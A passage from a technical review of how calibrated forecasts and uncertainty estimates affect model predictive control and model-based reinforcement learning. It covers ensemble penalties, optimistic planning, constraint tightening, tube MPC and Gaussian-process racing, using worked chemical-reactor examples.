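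When a decision involves a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. The recalibration algorithm searches for the assignment of forecasts to actions with the largest average errors, corrects those errors, and repeats. Zhao and colleagues tested it on images of skin lesions, using the example of a hospital deciding whether to treat. The real loss was generally much higher than the forecast loss before recalibration, but nearly matched it afterwards.

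A planner does not fit this setting well. It chooses among continuous sequences of actions, and the loss may depend on the current state as well as the outcome. The reactor's next temperature also depends on the cooling, whereas the hospital's decision does not change which disease the patient has.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) addresses the dependence on the state for forecasts of demand, disturbances or other agents. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of high demand every day, while the true chance is 60% on half of the days and 40% on the other half. The forecast is calibrated overall. But if the controller's plan loses one unit when demand is high on the first kind of day and gains one unit when it is high on the second kind, the controller overestimates the plan's expected value by 0.1 units every day.

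Preciado's test weights each forecast error by its effect on the value of the chosen plan, and requires the weighted errors to average zero:

$$\mathbb E\big[g(H,V)^\top (Y - V)\big] = 0.$$

$H$ is what the controller has observed, $V$ is the forecast, and $g$ is how much the chosen plan's value changes per unit change in the outcome. Checking calibration separately for each kind of day would also reveal the fault in this example.

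A controller that passes the test is right on average about the value of its own plan, but the plan may still be poor. Suppose action $a$ has the value $ap - a^2/2$ and the forecast of $p$ is 0. The controller then chooses $a = 0$, which has a value of 0 whatever $p$ is, so the forecast error does not bias its estimate of that value. But if $p$ is actually 1, the controller has missed a gain of 0.5 from choosing $a = 1$. Preciado uses this case to prove that calibration does not limit how far a plan can fall short of the best one.

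The decision-specific correction did not perform better in practice either. In a synthetic experiment where the controller carried out whole plans without replanning, the decision-specific correction reduced expected cost by 2.59%. A general-purpose correction with the same number of adjustable terms reduced it by 3.24% and did better in all 200 repetitions.

### Prediction sets and the worst case

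These notions of calibration concern average losses, but safety requirements concern the bad cases. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a risk-averse agent, one that wants the highest utility it can count on with probability $1-\alpha$. Suppose all it knows about the outcome is a prediction set $C(x)$ with coverage $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, they prove that its best rule is

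$$a = \arg\max_a \; \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y),$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the utility of action $a$ if the outcome is $y$. The agent looks up the worst outcome in the set for each action and picks the action for which that worst outcome is least bad. "Best" here means that no other rule has a higher guaranteed result across all distributions consistent with the coverage.

They also prove that, when a forecast is summarised as the right set, the rule does as well for a risk-averse agent as the best policy that knows the full distribution. The right set depends on the decision. If only high temperatures do harm, an interval that leaves out 5% of the probability at each end gains nothing by excluding the cold outcomes. Leaving out 10% at the top instead gives the same 90% coverage with a lower upper end, so the planner needs less cooling.

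This gives a theoretical basis for planning against the worst case in an interval. But the theory assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution that the agent's actions do not change, and the version for finite data also requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the new ones. The first assumption holds when predicting pedestrians who ignore the robot, but not when predicting the robot's own next state, which depends on the plan.

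### Calibrated forecasts of pedestrians

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested whether calibrated forecasts help a simulated robot cross a crowd under MPC. The robot's motion followed known equations, and neural networks were used only to predict the pedestrians' movements. They produced a two-dimensional bell curve for each pedestrian's position at each of 12 future steps. The planner had to keep the estimated probability of hitting each pedestrian at or below 20% at every step.

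The team trained four network designs on each of four sets of recordings, once with the usual likelihood objective and once with a new one. The new objective penalises errors in the predicted position, as well as any gap between the stated probability that a pedestrian ends up within each region of the bell curve and how often pedestrians actually do. It improved calibration in 15 of the 16 combinations. The robot's success rate rose in ten combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one, and the average success rate rose from 83% to 86%. The gains were larger on some sets of recordings, and in one combination collisions fell from 29% to 15% of runs.

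Each set of recordings supplied between 44 and 108 test runs, so a difference of two percentage points is only one or two runs. The experiment also does not separate calibration from caution, because correcting an overconfident forecast makes the robot keep a greater distance. In one combination, success rose from 80% to 91% even though the average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but the robot took twice as long to reach its goal.

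Some evidence favours adapting the calibration of models of the controlled system to local conditions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses a robot's camera images to adjust the uncertainty estimates of its dynamics model, and reports safer and more efficient plans than with one adjustment for all conditions.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

Malik and colleagues concede that an uncalibrated model may still work well if it ranks the actions correctly. A planner without constraints picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so distorted predictions don't change its choice if they leave the plans in the same order.

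*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared learned models of a controlled system and found no significant difference in planning performance, even between two models whose squared prediction errors differed by a factor of eight. All the models were well calibrated, so the comparison shows that planning can tolerate inaccurate predictions, but not that it can work without calibration.

*Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the objection. It simulated four autonomous boats mapping an oil spill. A learned model reconstructs the spill from the boats' measurements and estimates its own uncertainty at every location. Most of the planners use that uncertainty to decide where to measure next. The model describes the spill, not the boats' motion. The study combined four models with five planners on 60 simulated spills. Among the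 three neural-network models, the choice of model explained 80% of the variance in the final mapping error, and the choice of planner explained 1%. The best-calibrated model, an evidential network (a single network that outputs both a prediction and its uncertainty), had the lowest error under every planner.

The 80% figure overstates the effect of calibration on decisions, because each model both guided the boats and produced the final map. When the team used the evidential network to produce every map, the choice of model to guide the boats explained only 3.9% of the variance. All three networks guided the boats about equally well with planners that looked several steps ahead, but with two planners that considered only the next location, the median error was 11% to 37% higher under the other two networks' guidance than under the evidential network's.

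The planners rescaled every uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1, so they used only the ranking of locations. The ensemble ranked its errors fairly well, but the size of its uncertainty was far off, with a calibration error at least 17 times that of the evidential network. The ensemble still guided the boats almost as well as the evidential network did under the planners that looked ahead.

The ensemble failed at mapping the spill. Typically, 22% of the measurements in its training data were on the spill, but fleets guided by neural networks took 49% to 82% of theirs there. Under one planner, the ensemble's error fell until the boats had used a fifth of their travel budget, then almost doubled. Across the experiments, the ensemble grew more confident as its error increased. To test whether taking so many measurements on the spill was the cause, Casado-Pérez and colleagues applied the same measurement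 locations to a different spill, so that fewer of them fell on oil. This reduced the gap between the ensemble's error and the evidential network's lower error by almost half. The planner's choice of measurements had therefore made the ensemble less reliable.

A controller that compares a prediction with a fixed number, such as the 20% collision limit in the pedestrian experiment, needs calibrated predictions as well as a correct ranking. The reactor model whose 95% bound holds only 80% of the time ranks the two cooling settings correctly by risk, but a controller using that bound accepts the setting that breaks the requirement. Calibration also does not guarantee a correct ranking. The model that predicts a 2% risk after both strong and weak cooling is calibrated for the current policy, but a planner cannot use it to tell which setting is safer.

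## What happens when the planner optimises against the uncertainty estimate

A controller can include the uncertainty estimate in a plan's score, along with the predicted cost. The planner then optimises both and can exploit errors in both.

### Average, penalty and bonus

Suppose an ensemble has $E$ members and member $e$ predicts a cost of $\hat J_e(u)$ for plan $u$. Let $\bar J(u)$ be the average of these predictions and $\sigma(u)$ their standard deviation. The planner can minimise any of three scores:

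$$\text{average: } \bar J(u) \qquad\quad \text{penalty: } \bar J(u) + \lambda\,\sigma(u) \qquad\quad \text{bonus: } \bar J(u) - \lambda\,\sigma(u)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Papers on reinforcement learning maximise reward instead of minimising cost, so they subtract the penalty and add the bonus. With two members and $\lambda = 1$, the three scores can lead to three different choices, shown in bold:

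| Costs predicted by the two members | Average | Penalty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: 10 and 10 | 10 | **10** | 10 |
| Plan B: 5 and 14 | **9.5** | 14 | 5 |
| Plan C: 2 and 18 | 10 | 18 | **2** |

Averaging the predicted cost over the ensemble members favours plans with a low expected cost, however much the members disagree. A penalty on disagreement favours plans whose outcomes the members agree on, while a bonus for disagreement steers the controller towards situations where it can learn something.

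Averaging still reduces exploitation, because an error in one member has less effect. If one of four members underestimates a plan's cost by 8, the average falls by 2. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the model underestimated the chosen plan's cost by 3.2. If four members made independent errors of the same size, their average would underestimate the chosen plan's cost by 1.6. Averaging would not reduce any error that all members share.

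Evers and colleagues measured this effect in EfficientTDMPC, a controller that plans with MPPI and trains a policy network on the planner's results. The controller pairs each of four dynamics models with each of two value networks, which gives eight estimates of each plan's return. On four tasks, they planned twice from each of 512 recorded states, once using a single dynamics model and value network and once using the average of all eight estimates. They then executed the plans in the simulator and compared them with the policy network's action.

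Plans optimised on a single estimate had very high predicted returns but did much worse in the simulator, often worse than the policy network's action. Plans optimised on the average had a smaller predicted advantage, which agreed more closely with the simulator. The simulator supplied only the first three steps of the return and the learned value networks supplied the rest, so the test could miss an error that both networks share.

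The effect on control was less clear. When Evers and colleagues added only the ensemble to a controller with a single dynamics model, performance on four simulated tasks tended to improve, but the gain was not clearly larger than the variation between runs. A larger ensemble also takes more computation, because every model has to simulate every plan.

### What a penalty guarantees

A penalty has a clear justification if $\lambda\sigma$ is never smaller than the real prediction error. The score is then never below the real cost. If $s$ is the plan with the lowest score and $u$ is any other plan,

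$$J(s) \;\le\; \bar J(s) + \lambda\sigma(s) \;\le\; \bar J(u) + \lambda\sigma(u) \;\le\; J(u) + 2\lambda\sigma(u).$$

The outer inequalities follow from the error bound, and the middle one holds because $s$ has the lowest score. The chosen plan therefore costs at most $2\lambda\sigma(u)$ more than any alternative $u$, so it is nearly as good as the best plan the model can predict accurately.

An accurate $\sigma$ largely solves the earlier problem with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar plans. Without a penalty, the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, even though those plans are worse, because their prediction errors are larger. With $\lambda = 1$ it picks a familiar plan about 70% of the time, and with $\lambda = 2$ about 99% of the time.

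MOPO, a 2020 method for learning policies from a fixed dataset, starts from a penalty on the distance between the learned and the real dynamics. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this distance can't be calculated without knowing the real dynamics, so practical methods replace it with an estimated upper bound.

Suppose the estimate is too small for some plans. Write the real cost as $J(u) = \bar J(u) + z(u)\,\sigma(u)$, where $z$ is the model's underestimate in units of its own stated uncertainty. The penalised score is then

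$$\bar J(u) + \lambda\sigma(u) = J(u) + \big(\lambda - z(u)\big)\,\sigma(u).$$

If $z$ is greater than $\lambda$, the score is below the real cost. A planner with no penalty favours plans whose cost the model greatly underestimates. Adding the penalty makes it favour plans whose cost is underestimated by a large amount relative to the estimated $\sigma$, which are the plans for which the uncertainty estimate fails.

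### Ten overconfident plans

A few such plans are enough. Take the 1,000 equally good plans again, and suppose the model estimates $\sigma = 1$ for each. This is correct for 990 plans, but the errors for the other 10 have a standard deviation of 5.

The 95% intervals contain the real cost for 95% of the ordinary plans and 30% of the overconfident ones, so average coverage falls only to 94.4%. A test on 1,000 recorded cases would probably not detect this drop, because its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. But the planner picks one of the 10 overconfident plans about 95% of the time, and it underestimates the cost of its choice by an average of 7.7 instead of 3.2.

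| Overconfident plans out of 1,000 | Average coverage of the 95% intervals | Average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 94.4% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 88.5% | 12.5 |

No penalty on the model's output $\sigma$ helps, because $\lambda\sigma$ is the same for every plan and doesn't change their ranking. A rule that rejects plans with a high $\sigma$ wouldn't reject any of the 10 either. If the model output the correct $\sigma$ of 5 for these plans, a penalty with $\lambda = 3$ would reduce the chance of choosing one of them to about 1%.

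### How well penalties track the real error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how closely common uncertainty penalties follow the model's real error on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the hopper. They first tested the penalties on recorded data from policies other than those that had supplied the model's training data. Then they trained new policies inside the model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. To find the real errors, they replayed the model-generated steps of these exploitative policies in the physics simulator.

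The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 would mean that larger errors always have larger penalties.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, recorded data | Half-cheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, recorded data | Hopper, exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
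| Largest noise predicted by any member (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

All three penalties became less reliable on the steps that matter most for exploitation on the half-cheetah, but not on the hopper. The test is easier than real use because the exploitative policies were trained without a penalty, so their training did not favour errors that the penalty misses. Optimising a penalised score does favour those errors. Even when the correlation over many steps is high, a few estimates can still be badly overconfident, as they were for the 10 plans above.

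The size of the penalty matters, as well as how it ranks the steps. The ensemble's standard deviation and its variance rank the steps in the same order, but policies trained with the variance never did well on the hopper, while the variance gave large gains on the half-cheetah. When Lu and colleagues tuned a MOPO-style method on 12 datasets, the best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the type of penalty also varied. Tuning the weight, the type of penalty, the number of models and the length of the simulations raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. This search takes many trial runs, which are easy to do in a simulator but may be impossible on a physical plant.

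### Penalties in practice

An early driving study, *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019), found a large benefit from penalising a learned model's uncertainty. The team trained the model on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from an American motorway, then used it to train a policy network that steers, accelerates and brakes. The training cost penalised closeness to other cars, overlap with lane markings and the model's uncertainty, which the team estimated from the spread of the model's predictions under dropout.

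| Average over test drives | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Model uncertainty | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Distance driven | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Drives completed | 0% | 73.5% |

Without the penalty, the predicted cost was lower but the car crashed or left the road every time. A car that kept its speed and direction completed 16% of drives. With the penalty, more than a quarter of drives still failed, although the average uncertainty was very low. Some of these failures may be due to the test, in which the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not try to avoid collisions. The study also trained a policy in advance, so it did not test a planner that searches against the penalty at every step.

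Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) tested such a planner in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, with mixed results. They used MPPI with an ensemble of four models that predict video of a simulated robot arm. The planner took its predicted cost from one randomly chosen model and penalised the largest deviation of any model from the average prediction. Compared with a single model, this worked slightly better for pushing a block off a table, about equally well for pressing a button and slightly worse for opening a sliding door. Each setting had only two runs, so these differences may be due to chance. The penalty also counted disagreement about every pixel, including those irrelevant to the task.

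Evers and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. EfficientTDMPC regularly replans from stored states to produce new training examples for its policy network, and it applies the penalty to those plans. It computes $\sigma$ by dividing the standard deviation of the eight return estimates by $\sqrt 8$, which assumes that the estimates are independent. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes $\sigma$ too small, because the estimates share networks. Because of the division by $\sqrt 8$, a weight of 10 amounts to a penalty of about 3.5 standard deviations of the estimates.

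The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, such as walking with a simulated humanoid, but not on others. A plausible reason is that a fall ends the humanoid's episode, so following one overrated plan can lose all the later reward. When an episode always runs to full length, a bad attempt loses less reward and still provides useful data. On the humanoid task, a penalty weight of 10 worked better than 30, and on a simulated running dog, large weights lowered the reward.

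Applying the same penalty when the controller chose its actions brought no further gain on four humanoid tasks. These results support using a penalty to train a policy, but they give no evidence that the penalty protects a controller while it acts.

### Penalising distance to the data

Planning by gradient descent makes a penalty easier to exploit, because the planner follows the slope of $\sigma$ as well as the slope of the predicted cost. An ensemble's members can agree by chance at a point far from any data, which creates a false minimum in $\sigma$. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, therefore replaced ensemble disagreement with a smoothed distance to the training data:

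$$d_w(x)^2 = -w^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2w^2}\Big) + C.$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, the $x_i$ are the recorded pairs, $w$ sets the amount of smoothing, and the constant $C$ keeps the result positive. As $w$ shrinks, the formula approaches half the squared distance to the nearest data point. Suh and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with $w$ gradually reduced, almost surely ends at a data point.

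Distance also gives a bound on the model's error. If the error changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, and $x_c$ is the nearest data point, then

$$e(x) \le e(x_c) + L_e\,\|x - x_c\|.$$

For example, if a reactor model is off by 0.02 degrees at the nearest data point and $L_e$ is 0.1, its error at a distance of 3 is at most 0.32 degrees. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating $L_e$ from how quickly the error changes between recorded points, but this can miss a sharper change outside the data, such as when a robot touches an object. A distance penalty also leaves out the error at the data point. If an unmeasured valve makes the model wrong throughout its training data, plans that stay within the data receive almost no penalty.

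Comparing every simulated step with the whole dataset would be slow, so the team trained a network to output the slope of the penalty directly. They added noise to recorded points and had the network predict the direction back to the originals. Image diffusion models are trained the same way.

In the first test, a 60-step plan had to swing up a pole on a simulated cart. Without a penalty, the plan left the region covered by the data and failed. With the distance penalty, it stayed inside that region and succeeded. When ensemble disagreement was used instead, CEM eventually found better plans than gradient descent did, which suggests that gradient descent got stuck in false minima. In a hardware test, a robot pushed a box whose position the model tracked through several markers. The distances between the markers are fixed, but without the penalty the model predicted that they would change.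 With the penalty, predictions were much more stable, even though the model was trained on only 750 examples.

On standard simulated robots, the method scored higher than MOPO on seven of nine datasets. Poor tuning of MOPO may explain some of this lead. On one hopper dataset, Suh and colleagues report 109.2 for their method and 23.7 for MOPO, but Lu and colleagues reached 105.8 by tuning a MOPO-style method.

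Keeping the planner close to the training data can exclude useful plans, because a model can be accurate in regions the data doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues compared the 10% of steps that had the largest prediction errors with the rest. When one step was taken from each group, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher for the step with the larger error 90% of the time. When they grouped steps by distance from the data instead, it was higher for the more distant step 79% of the time. Ensemble penalties therefore allow some unfamiliar plans that the model predicts well, whereas a distance penalty discourages all unfamiliar plans. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of distance penalties, and add that their planner took one to two seconds per iteration, too slow for many robots.

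### Optimism and its hazard

Any penalty on uncertainty can slow learning, because a controller that avoids uncertain plans collects no data about them, so they stay uncertain. *COPlanner* (2023) handles this by subtracting uncertainty from the reward when its planner generates simulated experience for training a policy, and adding it when the planner chooses actions in the real environment.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, take optimism further with a method called H-UCRL. The planner chooses the actions and also the most favourable dynamics that the data allow:

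$$\min_{u,\;\eta}\; J \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat x_{k+1} = \mu(\hat x_k,u_k) + \beta\,\sigma(\hat x_k,u_k)\,\eta_k, \qquad -1 \le \eta_k \le 1.$$

The model predicts the next state as $\mu$ with a band of $\beta\sigma$ on either side, and $\eta_k$ determines where in the band the state lands. Each component of the state has its own $\eta$. An ordinary planner can solve this problem by treating $\eta$ as extra actions, although the controller executes only the real actions. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler implementation, which draws random values of $\eta$ at each simulated step and keeps the next state with the highest reward.

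This is deliberate model exploitation, and it can help a controller learn. The controller either finds a good plan or collects data showing that the favourable dynamics were wrong, which narrows the band at that point. Curi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable Gaussian process model, total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the band contains the real dynamics everywhere, and the regret bound grows exponentially with episode length.

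The first H-UCRL experiment was to swing up a pendulum, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for effort. Small swings incur the penalty without earning the reward, so they score worse than doing nothing. Without the penalty, planning on the average prediction also solved the task, but at the highest penalty only H-UCRL did. H-UCRL also learned faster on the half-cheetah task, even without an effort penalty. It had no advantage on two robot-arm tasks with quadratic rewards, which fits the earlier result that treating the estimated model as true works well for linear systems with quadratic costs.

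Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible model at random for each episode and plans as if it were true, did worse than H-UCRL on the harder tasks. Curi and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can give adequate one-step uncertainty bands even when none of its members is plausible over a whole trajectory.

All of these experiments ran in simulators, where a failed attempt to control a pendulum loses only one episode's reward. The theory assumes that the system returns to a known starting state after every episode, but a chemical reactor that overheats may never do so. A bound on total regret also allows individual episodes to go very badly, as long as they are rare enough.

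Optimism can cause a failure even if the average prediction is perfect. Suppose the reactor model's $\mu$ is exact, but its band extends 0.1 degrees either way. Since cooling is expensive, the most favourable dynamics are those in which each temperature is 0.1 degrees lower than predicted. H-UCRL therefore makes the same plans as the earlier controller whose predictions were 0.1 degrees too low. When cooling is limited, the first of those plans lets the reactor get too hot for full cooling to hold it before the next measurement can narrow the band.

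A controller can avoid this by using optimistic estimates only for the cost and pessimistic estimates for the constraints, as the algorithm of Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh does.

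## Turning prediction intervals into safety margins

A controller that is pessimistic about its constraints needs to know how far the real state can stray from the planned one. Suppose for now that it has a valid bound $\mathcal W$ on the one-step error $w_k$, so the real system follows

$$x_{k+1} = \hat f(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad w_k \in \mathcal W.$$

In the reactor, $\mathcal W$ is the interval from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ degrees.

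### Robust and stochastic constraints

Ordinary MPC applies the limit $g \le 0$ to the predicted state. Robust MPC requires the real state to meet it for every sequence of errors within the bound:

$$g(x_k,u_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } w_0,\dots,w_{k-1} \in \mathcal W.$$

Stochastic MPC accepts a small probability $\alpha$ of failure. Its version is a chance constraint:

$$\Pr\big(g(x_k,u_k) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

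*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) notes that robust control typically assumes known worst-case bounds and stochastic control assumes known distributions. A learned model provides neither, so engineers have to derive the bounds or distribution from its uncertainty estimate.

A planner cannot simulate every possible error. It usually plans a single trajectory against a stricter limit, which is constraint tightening. For a limit of the form $h^\top x \le b$, the two tightened versions are

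$$\text{robust: } h^\top \hat x_k \le b - \max_{e \in \mathcal E_k} h^\top e, \qquad \text{stochastic: } h^\top \hat x_k \le b - q_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_k h}.$$

$\mathcal E_k$ contains every possible deviation from the plan after $k$ steps, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the deviation. The stochastic version assumes the deviation is normally distributed, and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.64 for 95%.

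### Tightening the reactor's limit

For the reactor, the robust margin at each step is the error bound from the earlier calculation of error growth. For the stochastic margin, suppose the one-step errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, and the operators want a 95% probability of staying within the temperature limit at each step. The table gives the highest temperature the plan may contain.

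| Step | Robust, fixed actions | Robust, with feedback | Stochastic, fixed actions | Stochastic, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 15 | −4.20 | 2.80 | 1.09 | 2.91 |

If errors run uncorrected, the 3-degree limit on the planned temperature tightens to 0.4 degrees by the tenth step. At the eleventh, the actual temperature could deviate from the plan by 3.2 degrees, so if the reactor also has a lower limit of −3 degrees, no planned temperature can satisfy both limits. With the feedback rule $u = -0.7x$, the upper limit on the planned temperature never falls below 2.8 degrees.

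The stochastic limits are looser because independent errors partly cancel, but a learned model's errors often persist in one direction. A constant error of 0.05 degrees, or one standard deviation, adds up to 1.3 degrees over ten steps with fixed actions. With this error, a plan that reaches the stochastic limit of 2.24 degrees would end at 3.54 degrees.

### Tubes and feedback

A plan with feedback contains a nominal trajectory and a rule for correcting deviations from it:

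$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k).$$

Here $z_k$ and $v_k$ are the nominal state and action, and $K$ sets the strength of the correction. The regions around $z_k$ that contain the real state form the tube. The planner moves the centre of the tube and keeps the whole tube within the limits.

Corrections also use some of the actuator's capacity. With $K=-0.7$, the reactor can deviate by up to 0.2 degrees, so corrections can require 0.14 degrees of cooling. If the cooling system can remove only 0.5 degrees per step, the nominal plan may use at most 0.36.

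With $K=-1.2$, each deviation disappears after one step. The temperature margin falls to 0.1 and the cooling reserve to 0.12. But the plan must hold back the full 0.12 from its second action on, whereas the gentler rule needs only 0.07 at that action. The better rule therefore depends on which limit the plan approaches, and when. Choosing the feedback inside the optimisation lets the rule adapt to this, which a rule fixed in advance cannot do.

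Optimising $K$ directly is awkward, because the tube's width depends on powers of $1.2+K$. System level synthesis avoids this by choosing the effects of the feedback instead. The planner decides how much of each error should remain in the state at every later step. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, write the states and actions as

$$x_k = z_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi^x_{k,j}\,\xi_j, \qquad u_k = v_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi^u_{k,j}\,\xi_j,$$

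where $\xi_j$ is the error at step $j$, scaled to a maximum size of 1. The responses $\Phi$ have to obey the system's linear dynamics:

$$\Phi^x_{k+1,j} = A_k\Phi^x_{k,j} + B_k\Phi^u_{k,j}, \qquad \Phi^x_{j+1,j} = E_j.$$

$E_j$ is the size of the error bound at step $j$. In the reactor, an uncorrected error leaves deviations of 0.1, 0.12, 0.144 and so on. With feedback $K=-0.7$, the deviations are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The planner could instead choose 0.1, 0.05, 0, which takes corrections of 0.07 and then 0.06. The margin at each step is the sum of the absolute responses to all earlier errors. Since the equations are linear in $\Phi$, a linear system with convex costs and limits gives a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. The planner can therefore find the best nominal plan, feedback and tube together.

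A neural network is nonlinear, so Srinivasan and colleagues linearise it around the nominal plan and widen the margin to cover the resulting error. Their $E_k$ depends on the planned state and action through a learned covariance, which they rescale by conformal prediction. The planner can therefore steer towards regions where the model is accurate and the tube is narrow. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, their method was safer than using a fixed error bound or none. But as with an uncertainty penalty, the planner can exploit regions where the error is underestimated.

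### Safe at each step or over the whole plan

A 90% chance constraint at each step can leave the whole plan with a much lower probability of staying within the limit. Over 15 steps, if violations are independent, that probability is only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep the probability of no violations over 15 steps at 90% or higher, the planner can limit the failure probability at each step to $0.10/15$, or 0.67%, which corresponds to a 99.33% chance of satisfying the constraint at that step. With normally distributed errors, the margin grows from 1.28 to 2.47 standard deviations.

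If violations are independent, the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary, because the exact requirement would be 99.30%. But deviations along a plan are usually dependent, since each one includes part of the previous one. In the reactor with fixed actions, the deviations at steps 9 and 10 have a correlation of 0.99 even when the one-step errors are independent. If the reactor is too hot at step 9, it is usually too hot at step 10 as well, and the union bound counts this as two failures. In the extreme case where all 15 steps always fail together, 90% at each step would be enough.

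*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) avoids the sum by measuring the largest deviation over each whole test trajectory. One margin then covers the entire plan with the stated probability, but it is as wide at the first step as at the last.

Replanning raises the same question, because a controller may make thousands of plans. Srinivasan and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for a series of plans than for a single plan. A Gaussian process band that holds for all inputs at once avoids this problem if the system is deterministic, because a 95% guarantee then covers every step of every plan.

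### When the optimisation has no solution

A controller with a correct margin can still reach a state from which no safe plan exists. For example, the reactor can be cooled by at most 0.5 degrees per step, and the model predicts 0.1 too low. The planner minimises cooling, looks one step ahead and correctly tightens the limit from 3 degrees to 2.9. At 2.3 degrees, it predicts 2.66 without cooling, so it does not cool, and the reactor reaches 2.76. It then cools by 0.31, and the reactor reaches exactly 3. From there, the prediction is 3.0 even with full cooling, so no plan meets the tightened limit. With full cooling, the reactor reaches 3.1.

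A controller is recursively feasible if the existence of a safe plan now guarantees that one will exist at the next step, whatever error occurs within the bound. Designers usually achieve this with a terminal constraint, which requires the tube of predicted states to end in a set where a known control law can keep the system indefinitely. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses such a set to certify that the state stays within its limits at all future steps with a chosen probability.

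In the reactor, the set contains temperatures up to 2.5 degrees. Under full cooling from 2.5, the model predicts 2.4, and the worst error brings the temperature back to 2.5. If the tube has to end in the set, the planner cools by 0.26 at 2.3 degrees and the reactor settles at 2.5.

The size of this set depends on the stated error bound, so an interval that is too narrow or too wide does harm. The real error is 0.1 in every row of the table.

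| Stated error bound | Highest temperature that full cooling seems able to hold | Result from 2.3 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9 | The reactor reaches 2.76, 2.98 and then 3.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | The reactor settles at 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | No plan qualifies, although cooling by 0.26 would be safe |

With the narrow interval, the controller certifies its first two actions as safe, but the second leaves the reactor so hot that even full cooling can't bring it back under control. The wide interval is harmless only if the controller has a sensible fallback for when the optimisation fails.

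One response is to soften the constraint by letting the planner exceed the tightened limit by a slack $s \ge 0$, with a large penalty on $s$. The problem then always has a solution, and if the penalty is large enough, the slack is zero whenever possible. This keeps the controller running but does not guarantee that the reactor stays within the limit. With the wide interval, the planner would choose full cooling at 2.3 degrees, which is expensive but safe. At 3 degrees it would also choose full cooling, but the reactor would still reach 3.1.

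When the optimisation fails, the controller can also carry out the rest of the last valid plan and then switch to a fallback controller inside the terminal set. This preserves the guarantee if the old tube's error bound was right, because the tube still contains the state. It does not help if the optimisation failed because the bound was wrong.

### Cautious racing

Gaussian-process MPC applies these ideas to a model that supplies its own error estimate. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, used it to race remote-controlled miniature cars. Physical equations predict most of a car's motion, and a Gaussian process learns the errors in its velocities. The controller acts every 20 milliseconds and plans 30 steps ahead. It describes the car's position at each future step by a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma_k$ and reduces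 half the track width, $r$, to

$$\tilde r_k = r - \sqrt{\chi^2\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_k)}.$$

$\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_k)$ is the variance in the most uncertain direction, and $\chi^2$ sets the required probability.

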